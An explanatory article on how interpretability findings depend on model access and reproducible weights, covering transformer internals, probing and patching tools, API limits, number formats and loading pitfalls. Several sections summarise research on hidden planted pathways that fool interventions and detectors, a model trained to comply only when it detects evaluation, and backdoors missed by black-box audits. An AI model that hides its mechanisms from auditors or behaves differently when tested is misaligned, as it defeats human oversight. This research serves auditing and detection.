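# How interpretability findings depend on access to a model's internals and on reproducible weights

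## What is read inside a language model, and who can read it

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for each possible next token, where a token is a word or part of a word. The developer chooses the architecture and the training procedure, but nobody writes down how the trained network computes its probabilities. Interpretability research tries to work that out. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys the branch called mechanistic interpretability, in which researchers examine a model's parameters and intermediate results as well as its inputs and outputs. An internal reading is any measurement they compute from the parameters or intermediate results.

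Most people who use a language model cannot read its internals, because they reach it through an API (application programming interface), a service that accepts text and sends text back. Most people who can read them work for the developer or study open-weight models, whose developers have published the weights for anyone to download.

### One prompt through a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. One example is Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta with about eight billion weights. Its tokeniser splits the prompt "The capital of France is" into five tokens and looks up each token's number in a vocabulary of 128,256. The model then fetches a vector of 4,096 numbers for each token. This vector starts the residual stream, the running vector at each token position that every layer of a transformer reads from and adds to.

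Each of Llama 3.1 8B's 32 layers begins with 32 attention heads working in parallel. From the residual stream, a head computes three shorter vectors at every position, called the query, key and value. It compares the query at one position with the keys at that and earlier positions, and turns the match scores into shares that sum to one. It then mixes the values in those shares and adds the result to the stream. Heads therefore carry information between positions, so the position of "is" can receive something about "France". Next, the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) processes each position separately. It expands the vector to 14,336 numbers, called neurons, passes them through a nonlinear function and compresses the result back to 4,096 numbers. According to Barez and colleagues, MLPs often retrieve facts.

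If we leave out some rescaling steps, one layer turns the stream h into a new stream in two additions:

h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

Because each attention head and MLP only adds to the residual stream, the stream after the last layer equals the original token vector plus all of their outputs. Much of the field relies on this fact because it lets researchers split a computation into contributions from individual components.

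Finally, the model multiplies the stream at the final position by the unembedding matrix to get 128,256 logits, one raw score for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these into probabilities by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Some APIs return the logarithms of these probabilities, called log-probabilities. A sampling rule picks a token, presumably "Paris", and the process starts again with the longer text. The user sees only that word, although in the first pass the residual stream alone took on 5 × 4,096 values after each of 32 layers, or about 655,000 numbers in all.

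Weights are the entries of the model's matrices. Training sets them, and a file called a checkpoint records their values at one point in training. Activations are the numbers a model computes internally while processing a text, such as stream vectors, attention shares and neuron values. Serving software discards them, except for the keys and values, which it keeps for a while to avoid recomputing them. A gradient is the rate at which some chosen quantity, such as the log-probability of "Paris", changes as one weight or activation changes. Computing gradients requires an extra backward pass through the network, which an ordinary chat request never triggers. Two researchers can compare their weight files byte by byte, but each has to compute activations and gradients on their own hardware with their own software.

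### The tools

A list of 4,096 numbers means little to a person. Looking at single neurons is of limited help, because a neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. Researchers have built tools to work around this.

A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, trained to read a property from a model's activations. To build one, a researcher collects activations on labelled texts, such as true and false statements, fits a logistic regression to them and tests it on new texts. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain the information in a decodable form, but the model may not use it.

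The logit lens applies the unembedding matrix to the residual stream of a middle layer, although the model uses that matrix only after the last layer. This ranks the tokens at the middle layer, so a researcher can look for the layer at which "Paris" becomes the top-ranked token.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that rewrites activations as a sparse combination of features, each meant to be interpretable. An encoder turns the activation vector h into a much longer list of feature strengths z, and a decoder D rebuilds h from z. In the standard version, training minimises ‖h − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁, where the first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second pushes most feature strengths to zero, and λ sets the balance. For middle layers, Barez and colleagues give the standard size as four to eight features per dimension, which would mean roughly 16,000 to 33,000 features for Llama 3.1 8B.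 Each SAE fits one location in one model. Researchers have published ready-made sets, such as Gemma Scope for Google's Gemma 2 and Llama Scope for Llama 3.1 8B. Barez and colleagues also warn that many extracted features may be illusory or have no causal role.

Activation patching directly tests whether an activation affects the model's answer. The researcher runs the model on "The capital of Italy is" and saves an activation. They then run it on "The capital of France is", replace the matching activation with the saved one, and check whether the answer moves from "Paris" towards "Rome".

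Circuit discovery tries to identify a circuit, the subset of a model's components and connections thought to produce a behaviour. Some methods look for the smallest set of attention heads and MLPs that reproduces the behaviour across a dataset, while others trace how features lead to the answer on a single prompt. In both cases, the resulting graph may cover only part of what the model does.

A steering vector is a direction added to activations to change a model's behaviour. One common way to compute it is to subtract the average activation on one set of texts from the average on a contrasting set. Researchers have found a single direction in the residual stream that makes a model more or less likely to refuse requests, though Barez and colleagues caution that it may not be the only way the model represents refusal.

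### Levels of access

The usual vocabulary for access comes from work on outside testing of AI, and two reports from January 2026 set it out in detail. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) propose a taxonomy of access for outside evaluators, partly because the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without defining it. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue for independent audits of AI companies and list the kinds of access auditors might need.

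Black-box access is the ability only to send inputs and see outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information or control, such as token probabilities or fine-tuning (training the model further on one's own data). White-box access is full access to weights, activations and gradients. Outside-the-box access is knowledge of what the training data contained, how the company deploys the model, and what the company's own tests found. Charnock and colleagues classify this as "model information".

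| Access | Charnock and colleagues | Brundage and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Querying the model, including versions without safety training and versions from different points in training; raw chain of thought | Querying through an external interface and observing outputs |
| Grey-box | Log-probabilities, logits, observing embeddings and activations, fine-tuning, choice of sampling method | Chain of thought, logits, samples of internal logs |
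| White-box | Viewing and changing activations, gradients and logits; fine-tuning with a custom objective; full access to safety classifiers | Weights, architecture, training data and all internal components |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, deployment settings, internal evaluations, safety measures | Model specifications, training documentation, checkpoint histories, evaluation records, system logs |

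The two reports divide access levels differently. Charnock and colleagues classify chain of thought, the text a reasoning model produces before its answer, as black-box, while Brundage and colleagues classify it as grey-box. The difference is understandable because chain of thought is output text, but companies often hide it.

A more important difficulty is that "access to activations" alone doesn't specify which experiments are possible. Probing only requires reading activations, while patching and steering require changing them during the run. Charnock and colleagues classify observing activations as grey-box access, and both viewing and changing them as white-box access. Their white-box row also omits the weight file. They think a developer could offer white-box tools through an API while keeping the parameters on its servers, whereas Brundage and colleagues require full visibility into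 the weights.

In practice outsiders rarely get this far. Brundage and colleagues describe black-box access as typical of most current third-party evaluations.

### What commercial APIs return

An ordinary customer gets black-box access, with a few grey-box extras that have become scarcer on the strongest models.

OpenAI's *Create a model response*, the reference page for the company's main interface, lists seven kinds of additional output that a developer can request. Five concern tools and inputs, such as the sources of a web search. Another is an encrypted copy of the model's reasoning, which the developer can pass back in a later turn but cannot read. The last is the log-probability of each output token and its leading alternatives.

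OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to drop log-probabilities from their requests unless reasoning effort is set to "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't offer that setting, so neither returns log-probabilities. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna still can, with reasoning switched off. The same rule applies to temperature, which controls how random the sampling is. A researcher therefore cannot set GPT-6 Astra to give its most probable token every time, which would have been the simplest way to make two runs comparable.

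Anthropic returns less. *OpenAI SDK 相容性*, the Chinese edition of its compatibility guide, lists the log-probabilities field as always empty in the endpoint that imitates OpenAI's interface. The "system fingerprint", which OpenAI introduced to let customers notice changes in the serving set-up, is also always empty. Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* states that users cannot turn off the models' reasoning and that requests which prefill the reply by supplying its opening words return an error. Users can see reasoning as summaries or progress updates.

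API users lost another control with Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* announces that API accounts can no longer edit the messages, tools or system prompt around a block of reasoning during a conversation. The change is meant to hinder distillation, the training of a rival model on Claude's outputs, but it also makes it harder to run a natural black-box experiment, which is to keep the reasoning fixed and change what came before it.

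Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, introduced log-probabilities for Gemini on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform, and wrote that "The model's reasoning is no longer a black box". That overstates what they show, since log-probabilities describe only the last step of the computation. Users have since reported losing access to them on newer Gemini models. A developer who started the forum thread *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* quoted an error message stating that the preview versions of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro did not support the feature, which had worked until that day. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, another user, J_Kvt, reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash returned no log-probabilities, though the older Gemini 2.5 Flash still did.

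Activations, gradients and weights appear nowhere among these options.

### Number formats

The tables in the two access reports don't list the number format in which the developer runs the model. Computers store each number in a fixed number of bits, and the format determines which values those bits can represent. Any other value is rounded to a neighbouring one that the format can represent.

A floating-point format divides its bits into a sign, an exponent and a fraction. The exponent bits set how large and how small a number can be, and the fraction bits set how closely spaced the numbers are between one power of two and the next. With m fraction bits, neighbouring numbers from 2^e up to 2^(e+1) are 2^(e−m) apart. INT8 instead stores whole numbers from −128 to 127 with a separate scale factor, so its gaps are the same size everywhere. The table shows how each format stores 1.3, with an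 INT8 scale chosen to cover −4 to 4.

| Format | Bits: sign, exponent, fraction | Gap between 1 and 2 | 1.3 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 1, 8, 23 | 0.00000012 | 1.29999995 |
| FP16 | 1, 5, 10 | 0.00098 | 1.2998 |
| BF16 | 1, 8, 7 | 0.0078 | 1.2969 |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 1, 4, 3 | 0.125 | 1.25 |
| FP8 (E5M2) | 1, 5, 2 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| INT8 | 8-bit whole number and a scale | 0.031 | 1.2913 |

Quantisation means storing weights, and sometimes activations, in fewer bits. FP16 and BF16 both use 16 bits. FP16 is eight times more precise, but its largest value is 65,504, while BF16 has nearly the same range as FP32, up to about 3.4 × 10³⁸. The two versions of FP8 divide their eight bits differently between range and precision. In INT8, a group of values shares one scale, so a single large value makes the others less precise. If the largest value in a group is 40 instead of 4, the gap between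 the numbers that can be stored grows tenfold for the whole group.

These gaps matter for internal readings because the residual stream is a long sum. Suppose one entry of the stream is 100 and an attention head adds 0.2. Between 64 and 128, BF16 numbers are 0.5 apart, so a stream stored in BF16 stays at 100 and the head's contribution to that entry is lost. FP16 gives 100.1875, and FP32 is within four millionths of 100.2. A researcher who measures what that head wrote into the stream could therefore find a contribution in one format and none in another, even with the same weights and prompt.

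An internal reading depends on access to the weights, activations or gradients it requires. It also depends on reproducibility, meaning that a second person who loads what should be the same model and gives it the same text would get the same reading.

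## Which conclusions require weights, activations or gradients

Interpretability researchers use similar verbs for claims of very different strength, such as "the output depends on this word", "the model represents this concept" and "the model uses this concept". Each claim requires a different experiment, and therefore different access to the model. The table lists the least access that can support each of five common claims.

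| Claim | Least access | Typical experiment | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The output depends on this input word" | Outputs | Change the word and compare the answers | How the model gets from the word to the answer |
| "The model represents X" | Reading activations | Train a probe for X and test it on new texts | Whether later layers use X |
| "The model uses X" | Changing activations | Patch, remove or add X and watch the output | Whether the model works the same way on ordinary text |
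| "This circuit does it" | Changing activations many times, with gradients to narrow the search | Test many sets of components | Whether another circuit would do as well |
| "This weight matrix implements it" | Weights | Read the matrix, edit it and run the model again | Whether real inputs ever bring it into play |

Anyone with the weights can run every experiment in the table, while someone who can only read activations is limited to the first two rows.

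### What each kind of access adds

Outputs can support a causal claim as long as the cause is in the prompt. A researcher who changes "France" to "Italy" and sees "Paris" become "Rome" has run a controlled experiment on the input. Log-probabilities make the experiment more sensitive, because a change of wording may make "Paris" less likely even though it remains the most likely answer. To detect this with only text, a researcher has to sample both prompts many times and compare how often each answer comes up.

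Claims about what happens between prompt and answer require access to a model's internals. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) sort such claims using Judea Pearl's ladder of evidence. The ladder rises from association to intervention to counterfactuals, which concern what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. In their running example, a probe that predicts refusal from a layer's activations shows only that refusal can be decoded there. An earlier layer might, for instance, detect violent language, leave a trace in the probed layer, and cause the refusal by another route. Strictly speaking, a successful probe therefore supports a weaker claim than "the model represents X".

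To show that a model uses a piece of information, a researcher has to change that information inside the model. In *The price of knowing how a network computes*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this in five instruction-tuned models (models further trained to follow requests). The models originally refused between 65 and 91% of 572 harmful requests. Removing a single direction from the residual stream reduced this to at most 1.4%, and adding such a direction made the models refuse at least 94.5% of harmless requests. Counting refusals without changing the models' internals could not have shown that the models use these directions when they refuse.

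A circuit claim is harder to establish because it means that a particular set of components is enough, and often also that no smaller set is. He et al. patched sets of attention heads with their outputs on a second prompt and measured how often the model then preferred that prompt's answer. They counted a set as sufficient if this happened on more than a chosen share of prompts, such as 90%. Finding one sufficient set of three heads proves that three are enough, but proving that no smaller set works requires ruling out every single head and every pair. That took about a thousand interventions for all the single heads in a model, and 100,000 to 300,000 for all the pairs. Sets with success rates close to the threshold also need more trials, and halving the distance to the threshold roughly quadruples the number. Researchers usually use a method that takes less computation, running one batch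 of prompts and judging the claim by the average. With 100 prompts, this method wrongly accepted claims 38% of the time when the true success rate was half a percentage point on the wrong side of the threshold.

Gradients help to narrow the search. Suppose m is the output score and a researcher wants to replace the activation a with a*. The resulting change in m is approximately

(a* − a) · ∂m/∂a

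One backward pass gives ∂m/∂a, the gradient of the metric m with respect to the activation a, for every component. The researcher can use these gradients to rank thousands of possible patches by estimated effect without running them. These estimates are reliable only for small changes, so the researcher still needs to test the top candidates with real interventions.

A claim about a weight matrix concerns the checkpoint itself. With the weights, a researcher can multiply a neuron's output vector by the unembedding matrix to see which tokens the neuron directly promotes, or set a matrix to zero and run the model again. Activations can also reveal weights, so the two are less separate than the table suggests. If a matrix W maps x to y = Wx, anyone who records x and y for enough linearly independent values of x can solve for W.

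Papers don't always distinguish between these claims. Joshi and colleagues annotated 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and judged that about half could be read as claiming more than the experiment supported. In a typical case, a paper calls a patching result "the circuit". The count depends on how they interpreted verbs such as "encodes", which some researchers use loosely, so it reflects the field's vocabulary as much as its mistakes.

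### The same outputs from different mechanisms

He and colleagues prove that output tests can fail to provide any evidence about a mechanism. Their central quantity, D*, is the average evidence per trial that distinguishes the true mechanism from the closest mechanism for which the claim would be false, assuming the experimenter chooses the best trials available. To be sure of confirming a true claim, while confirming a false one with probability at most α, the experimenter needs at least log(1/α)/D* trials on average. If every available trial has the same distribution of results under both mechanisms, D* is zero, and no number of trials is enough.

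One example is a pair of small networks whose noisy units switch on and off. One network has feedback loops, and the other passes the signal along a chain. At the moment when they respond, both give each output with the same probability for each input, so someone who only sets inputs and reads outputs at that moment can never tell them apart. Recording one interior unit gives odds of 20 to 1 in favor of the correct network after about 17 trials, and recording all four units gives the same odds after about four.

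Trained language models have a looser version of the same problem. He et al. compared ten training runs of Pythia-160m, a small open model, that differed only in their random seed. One task was indirect-object identification, in which the model should complete "Anna and Tom were leaving, and Tom handed the keys to" with "Anna". All ten models were 91 to 99% accurate. In two of them, a single attention head was enough to carry the answer. Four models needed two heads and three needed three. In the tenth, no pair was enough, and the smallest set the search found had five. The ten models do not compute identical functions, so a long enough list of prompts would presumably distinguish them, but the outputs wouldn't show which models had a one-head circuit.

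In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) hid an extra mechanism inside working language models. They could switch it off, so they knew which experimental results depended on it.

They built the hidden mechanism from ReLU units. A ReLU (rectified linear unit) passes on its input if the input is positive and otherwise gives zero. Each planted unit reads the vector x that enters one layer's MLP at the last token position, and computes

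a(x) = max(0, u · x − b)

where u is a direction and b is a threshold. In the simplest version the unit then adds a(x)w to the residual stream, where w is a fixed vector that favours one answer. To choose b, Liu and Chen ran all their benchmark prompts through the model, found the largest value that u · x reached, and added a small margin δ:

b = max(u · x over all benchmark prompts) + δ, with δ > 0

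On every benchmark prompt, u · x − b is therefore at most −δ, which is negative. The unit outputs exactly zero and adds nothing to the stream, so the rest of the computation is unchanged and no output test on those prompts can detect the unit. Activations and gradients from the same prompts don't reveal its effect either. Its activation and the gradient through it are always zero, because a ReLU is flat below its threshold. A researcher would have to find the unit in the weights or trigger it with a different input.

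An intervention can trigger the planted unit by pushing u · x above the threshold b, which no benchmark prompt does. Suppose u · x runs from −3 to 3 on the benchmark, with a standard deviation of 1, and δ is 0.5, so that b is 3.5. On the prompt "The king from Paris said that", the model's logit for "he" is 2 higher than its logit for "she". A researcher then changes the activations in the direction of those from a matching prompt about a queen. If this pushes u · x to 4.5, the planted unit outputs 4.5 − 3.5 = 1. Liu and Chen scaled most units so that exceeding the threshold by one standard deviation moves the difference between the two logits by about 3. With that scaling, the lead of 2 for "he" becomes a lead of about 1 for "she".

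In this example, the model's own computation still favoured "he", and a unit that had never been active on any benchmark prompt changed the result to the answer the researcher expected. The researcher's conclusion that the model gets gender from the activations in question therefore doesn't follow.

A prompt outside the benchmark might also trigger the unit, so the construction doesn't prove that the unit is impossible to detect from outputs. Half of the planted units would be hard to detect this way, because they read directions in which the model's activations barely vary on the benchmark.

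### Interventions that succeed for the wrong reason

Liu and Chen planted pathways in GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B, which range from 124 million to about 7 billion parameters. The two tasks were choosing "he" or "she" and making a verb agree with its subject. Each modified configuration had 24 planted units, and the main study ran about 1.4 million interventions across 928 configurations.

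The planted units acted in four ways. Some wrote directly to the residual stream, some fed an extra signal into one existing neuron, and some spread that signal over 64 neurons. These three kinds were visible in individual units, which took values outside their range in ordinary runs. The fourth kind, called in-range, spread the signal over 128 neurons and kept each neuron within its usual range, so only the combination was unusual.

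The clearest failures came from distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses gradient descent to find a direction in the residual stream such that swapping the component along it between two prompts also swaps their answers. On the gender task, when the planted pathways were visible at unit level, 81–100% of DAS's successes got more than half of their decision margin from them. In GPT-2 small, the trained direction worked on 87–91% of test examples, but 90–95% of those successes ran through the planted pathways. A success rate that high would normally count as good evidence that the model stores gender in that direction. The planted pathways were evidently easier for gradient descent to exploit than the model's own mechanism.

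The problem was milder where the model's own signal was strong. On verb agreement, at most 7% of successes ran through the unit-visible pathways in GPT-2 small, but as much as 76% did in Qwen2.5-7B. On the gender task, in-range pathways accounted for 6–25% of the successes of distributed alignment search (DAS).

Checking whether an intervention creates unusual activations at the place where the researcher makes it did not expose false successes, meaning those that depended on a planted pathway. Liu and Chen scored detectors by AUROC, which measures how well a detector ranks positives above negatives, with 0.5 for chance and 1 for a perfect ranking. On the gender task, two distance measures from earlier research scored between 0.21 and 0.46 at picking out the false successes, which means these tended to look more natural than the genuine ones.

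Liu and Chen's own detector, Hidden-Pathway Contribution, forces each MLP neuron later in the network into the range it has in ordinary runs with the same answer, then measures how much of the decision disappears. It scored 0.82–1.00 on unit-visible pathways in every model.

Forcing neurons into their usual range does little when they are already within it, and in the three larger models the score fell to 0.39–0.70. A variant that first moves the whole pattern of neuron values towards similar patterns from ordinary runs scored 0.73–0.85 in the Pythia models and on verb agreement in Qwen2.5-7B. On the gender task it scored only 0.48 in Qwen2.5-7B and 0.57 in GPT-2 small, which is close to guessing.

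Prevention looks more promising, at least in GPT-2 small, the only model in which Liu and Chen tried it. When they penalised unusual downstream activity while training DAS on the gender task, the share of successes that ran through unit-visible pathways dropped from at least 98.5% to under 5%. The success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%.

It is unclear how often hidden pathways cause false successes in ordinary models. In unmodified versions of the four models, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions relied heavily on out-of-range activity. The exception, in Qwen2.5-7B, was a restricted form of DAS that could not use the direction ordinary DAS had found. In one verb-agreement setting, 49 of its 154 successes relied on such activity. But when Liu and Chen applied the same check to planted in-range pathways, it detected at most 2.6% of the false successes, so a low count is almost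 no evidence that such pathways are absent. Several detector scores also changed when they re-ran one GPT-2 configuration on a different GPU.

White-box access is therefore necessary for establishing a mechanism, but it also makes new mistakes possible. An auditor with only outputs could not have made the DAS error, because DAS requires changing activations, but could not have discovered it either, because both the detector and the off switch work inside the model. Partial access can also make different mechanisms look the same. When He and colleagues left one unit of a four-unit network unrecorded, very different mechanisms produced identical one-step recordings of the other three.

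### The dispute over black-box audits

An AI audit is a structured evaluation of a system against set criteria. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues that auditors with black-box access have to guess which inputs matter, because there are far too many to try. They can easily miss jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) and backdoors (behaviours that appear only after a hidden trigger). A finite number of queries can reveal a failure but can't prove there are none without further assumptions. Black-box auditors also can't examine a model separately from the filters around it, and a developer who knows the tests can correct the answers without correcting the underlying flaw. Asking a model to explain itself is a poor substitute for examining its internals, because models' stated reasons tend not to match how they reached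 their answers.

Auditors with white-box access can alter activations directly, fine-tune the model to bring out dormant capabilities, and use gradients to search for inputs that cause failures. Casper and colleagues note that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from white-box searches on open models and also worked on the closed ones. They concede that some black-box attacks are competitive against language models, and that human-written prompts are among the most effective.

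Casper and colleagues use sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to users, to illustrate how internals could help rule out a behavior. If no classifier could tell from a model's activations whether the user had claimed to be conservative or liberal, they would take this as stronger evidence against political pandering than a set of transcripts that show none. In principle they are right, because a model can't act on information it doesn't have. But an auditor can only try some classifiers, and a failed linear probe doesn't rule out information in another form. A capable model would presumably also represent a political view that the user has just stated, so a probe would detect it whether or not the model panders.

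*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) formalizes the case against relying on outputs. If models can detect signs that they are being tested, two models can behave identically in every test and differently elsewhere. Passing the tests then shows only that a model complies under those conditions. To demonstrate this, Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B to comply perfectly when prompts contained explicit signs of evaluation, but not in equivalent contexts without them. This shows that such models can exist, but not that commercial models behave this way. Output tests can still find violations and measure compliance under the conditions they cover.

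Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that an audit needs at least black-box access. They point out that training data, training procedures and a bare architecture don't determine how the finished model behaves, while querying it gives direct evidence of its behavior. Auditors can query a system before its release and test it on situations that haven't yet arisen. They can also reuse the same test when the developer changes the architecture, and the developer doesn't have to reveal trade secrets. Cen and Alur also write that the results are "guaranteed to be faithful to how the AI system would behave in practice".

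New York City's Local Law 144 requires a yearly bias audit of automated hiring tools, in which auditors compare how often a tool selects people of different sexes and races. The law is about the tool's effects, and an auditor who knows the distribution of applicants can estimate selection rates by sampling.

The papers by Cen and Alur and by Casper and colleagues are more compatible than their titles suggest. Cen and Alur say that black-box access isn't always sufficient, and they cite Casper and colleagues on what more access can add. The white-box access that Casper and colleagues want includes querying the model.

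Cen and Alur are right when a claim is about how often a behaviour occurs. Whether a hiring tool selects women less often than men is a question about outputs, and a large enough sample would answer it at least as well as a complete circuit diagram. Output tests can also cover the whole product, including filters and hidden instructions, while someone with only the weights may be studying just one part of it. These tests don't depend on a system's architecture, which is useful for measuring behaviour but also means they can't establish a mechanism, because they can't distinguish between systems that produce the same outputs.

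"Guaranteed" is too strong, because the result holds only if the auditor queries the system that customers use, under the same conditions, and the system does not behave differently when tested. Cen and Alur themselves list the manipulation of audits as an unsolved concern.

Casper and colleagues are right that outputs alone can't establish why a model behaves as it does, or that a failure will never occur. Barez and colleagues agree that behavioural tests can confirm that a capability is present but not that it is absent. Neither point shows that white-box auditors can already prove absence. Casper and colleagues hope that a thorough understanding of a model's computations would allow this, but they acknowledge that scaling such analysis is an open challenge. A researcher with full access and a purpose-built detector can still miss the in-range pathways, which is a reason for caution. The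 case for white-box access is stronger for finding failures than for certifying that there are none.

The distinction also affects what a clean audit means. Cen and Alur treat an audit as a hypothesis test. If the law presumes that a system complies, the auditor needs evidence to overturn that presumption, and failing to find a violation is not statistically significant evidence of compliance. The company then has little reason to offer more access. If the law presumes non-compliance, the company must supply the evidence to overturn that presumption, which gives it a reason to offer more access when outputs alone aren't convincing.

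## What has to match when a model is loaded

Loading turns files on a disk into a network that can run. To reproduce a measurement of a model's internals, a researcher has to load the same checkpoint in the same number format, with the same adapters (small files of extra trained weights) if there are any. The library also has to run the network in the same way and make the same changes to its weights. Mistakes are easy to miss because a model loaded differently usually still runs and writes sensible text.

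### The files

Hugging Face, a website that hosts open-weight models, keeps each model in a repository with a version history. Its Python library, Transformers, fetches a model by name with the function from_pretrained. A researcher who gives only the name gets the repository's current version, which the developer may have changed since the original experiment. To request a specific version, the researcher can add a revision, which can be a commit hash, branch or tag. A commit hash is the safest choice because it always identifies the same files, whereas a developer can move a branch or tag to different ones.

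A repository may hold the same weights in more than one file format. According to Hugging Face's *Loading models*, from_pretrained loads safetensors files when available, but another script may open an older pickle file stored beside them. A SHA-256 hash, a fingerprint of a file's bytes, shows whether two files are identical. Files with different hashes can still hold the same weights, because saving the same numbers in another format changes the bytes, so the researcher then has to compare the weights directly.

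The configuration file and the tokeniser also have to match. The configuration holds settings that aren't weights. A different tokeniser may split the prompt differently, which comparing the token numbers would reveal.

Identical files can produce different matrices in memory. The loader in version 5 of Transformers can reshape and merge stored matrices as it reads them, so the record should include the library version too.

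### The number format

Until version 5, Transformers loaded weights in FP32 unless the user specified another format. Version 5 uses the checkpoint's format by default, so upgrading the library can change the format even if the researcher's script stays the same. Loading BF16 weights in FP32 preserves every weight exactly, but the arithmetic that follows is more precise than it would be in BF16.

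Asking for a format explicitly hasn't always worked either. Transformers ignored the requested format and kept the saved one for composite checkpoints such as Qwen3.5, which contain a language model within a larger multimodal one, according to the library's *Honor a concrete dtype in AutoModel for composite checkpoints*. The developers fixed this in 2026. A researcher can catch such bugs by printing the format of the loaded matrices.

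The number format a model is loaded in can matter a great deal. In *Transformers as Generic Deep Neural Networks*, Salishev, Volkovich and Granichin (2026) ran Pythia-70M on Wikipedia text. Its loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct next token, was 4.55 nats in FP32 and 6.68 in BF16. The typical probability of the correct token therefore fell from about 1 in 95 to 1 in 800.

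The cause is a large offset shared by all of the model's logits. Their median is 1,061, while the top two typically differ by only 0.73. In exact arithmetic the offset has no effect, because adding a constant to every logit doesn't change the softmax output. But BF16 numbers between 1,024 and 2,048 are 8 apart, so logits of 1,061.0 and 1,060.3 both round to 1,064, and the ranking of the two tokens is lost.

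With BF16 weights and FP32 arithmetic the loss was only 4.56, so rounding the weights barely raised it. Salishev and colleagues trace 1.7 nats of the increase to the final multiplication by the unembedding matrix and the other 0.4 to attention. Reporting only that "we loaded the weights in BF16" therefore omits the format of the arithmetic, which is what mattered here.

### Identical weights, different activations

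Bakshi (2025) describes a subtler case in *Logit Divergence Between Models Differently Converted to torch.bfloat16*. Bakshi made two BF16 copies of SmolLM2-135M, one by requesting BF16 in `from_pretrained` and the other by loading the model first and then converting it with `.to(torch.bfloat16)`. All 273 weight tensors matched, yet only 35% of the logits were equal on the three-token prompt "Gravity is". The average difference between the copies' activations grew from 0.002 after the first layer to 0.15 after the last, where the largest difference was 6. Bakshi didn't find the cause.

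The cause is almost certainly the model's rotary frequencies. In rotary position embedding (RoPE), the model rotates pairs of numbers in each query and key by an angle equal to the token's position times a fixed frequency, so that attention heads can account for the distance between tokens. The library calculates these frequencies from the configuration and stores them in a buffer, an array in the model that isn't a trained weight. The first method leaves this buffer in FP32, while the second converts everything, including the buffer, to BF16.

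Comparing the weights could not have revealed this. In *Unexpected `inv_freq` buffers in the checkpoint*, sadra-barikbin pointed out that the state dict, the list of tensors Bakshi compared, has not included the frequencies since version 4.32 of Transformers.

Bakshi's measurements fit this explanation. In the first layer, the queries, keys and values were identical before the rotation, and the difference appeared only after attention. The first token is at position 0, where the angle is zero at any frequency, and its printed logits agree in both copies. As one of three tokens, it accounts for nearly all of the 35% that matched. Bakshi didn't try restoring the frequencies, but the same test on Llama 3.2 1B confirms the explanation for that model. Rounding the buffer changes the logits, and restoring the FP32 values makes them match exactly.

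When rotary embedding frequencies are stored in BF16, the error in the rotation angle grows with the distance between tokens. BF16 stores a frequency of 0.7 as 0.69922, so for two tokens 1,000 positions apart the angle is off by 0.78 radians, or about 45 degrees. *When Precision Meets Position* also reports that BF16 makes rotary embeddings deviate from their intended behaviour, especially in long contexts. A test on a short prompt can therefore understate the error.

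### Changes that leave the output the same

Libraries also rewrite weights, usually to make a model easier to analyse or compress. Several of these changes would leave every output probability the same in exact arithmetic, but they change the internal values a researcher reads.

They rely on normalisation, a rescaling step that the model applies to the residual stream before most attention blocks and MLPs read it. In GPT-2 and Pythia this step is LayerNorm. For a stream vector h with mean m and standard deviation s, and leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, it computes

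n = (h − m**1**) / s

and then passes g ⊙ n + b to the next matrix. Here **1** is a vector of ones, g and b are trained vectors, and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. Llama models use RMSNorm, which doesn't subtract the mean and has no b. It divides h by the square root of the average squared entry and multiplies by g.

**Folding** moves g and b into the matrix W and bias c that come next:

W(g ⊙ n + b) + c = (W diag(g)) n + (Wb + c)

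TransformerLens, an open-source interpretability library, can fold a normalisation layer's scale g and bias b into the linear layer that follows. If that layer has weight matrix W and bias c, the library stores W diag(g) as the new matrix and Wb + c as the new bias, and the layer computes the same result. The residual stream doesn't change, but the weight matrix does, and so do activations recorded just after normalisation, which become the normalised vector n instead of g ⊙ n + b. Folding also affects the logit lens, which uses the unembedding matrix to convert the residual stream into token scores. A researcher who applies the original unembedding matrix directly to the stream leaves out g, and can get a different ranking of tokens. The library's guide *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode* recommends folded weights for this analysis.

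**Centring** works because LayerNorm subtracts the mean, so adding the same number to every entry of the stream doesn't change anything the model reads from it. The library can subtract the mean from everything written to the stream, including the token embeddings and the outputs of attention and MLPs. Each stream vector h becomes h − m**1**, and LayerNorm gives the same n as before. RMSNorm doesn't subtract the mean, so centring would change the output of a model that uses it.

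The library can also centre the unembedding matrix, which subtracts the same number from every logit at a position. This changes the logits but not the log-probabilities, so log-probabilities are better for comparing two loading methods. In Pythia-70M, centring in FP32 before converting to BF16 should remove the shared offset of about 1,000 and much of the resulting rounding error.

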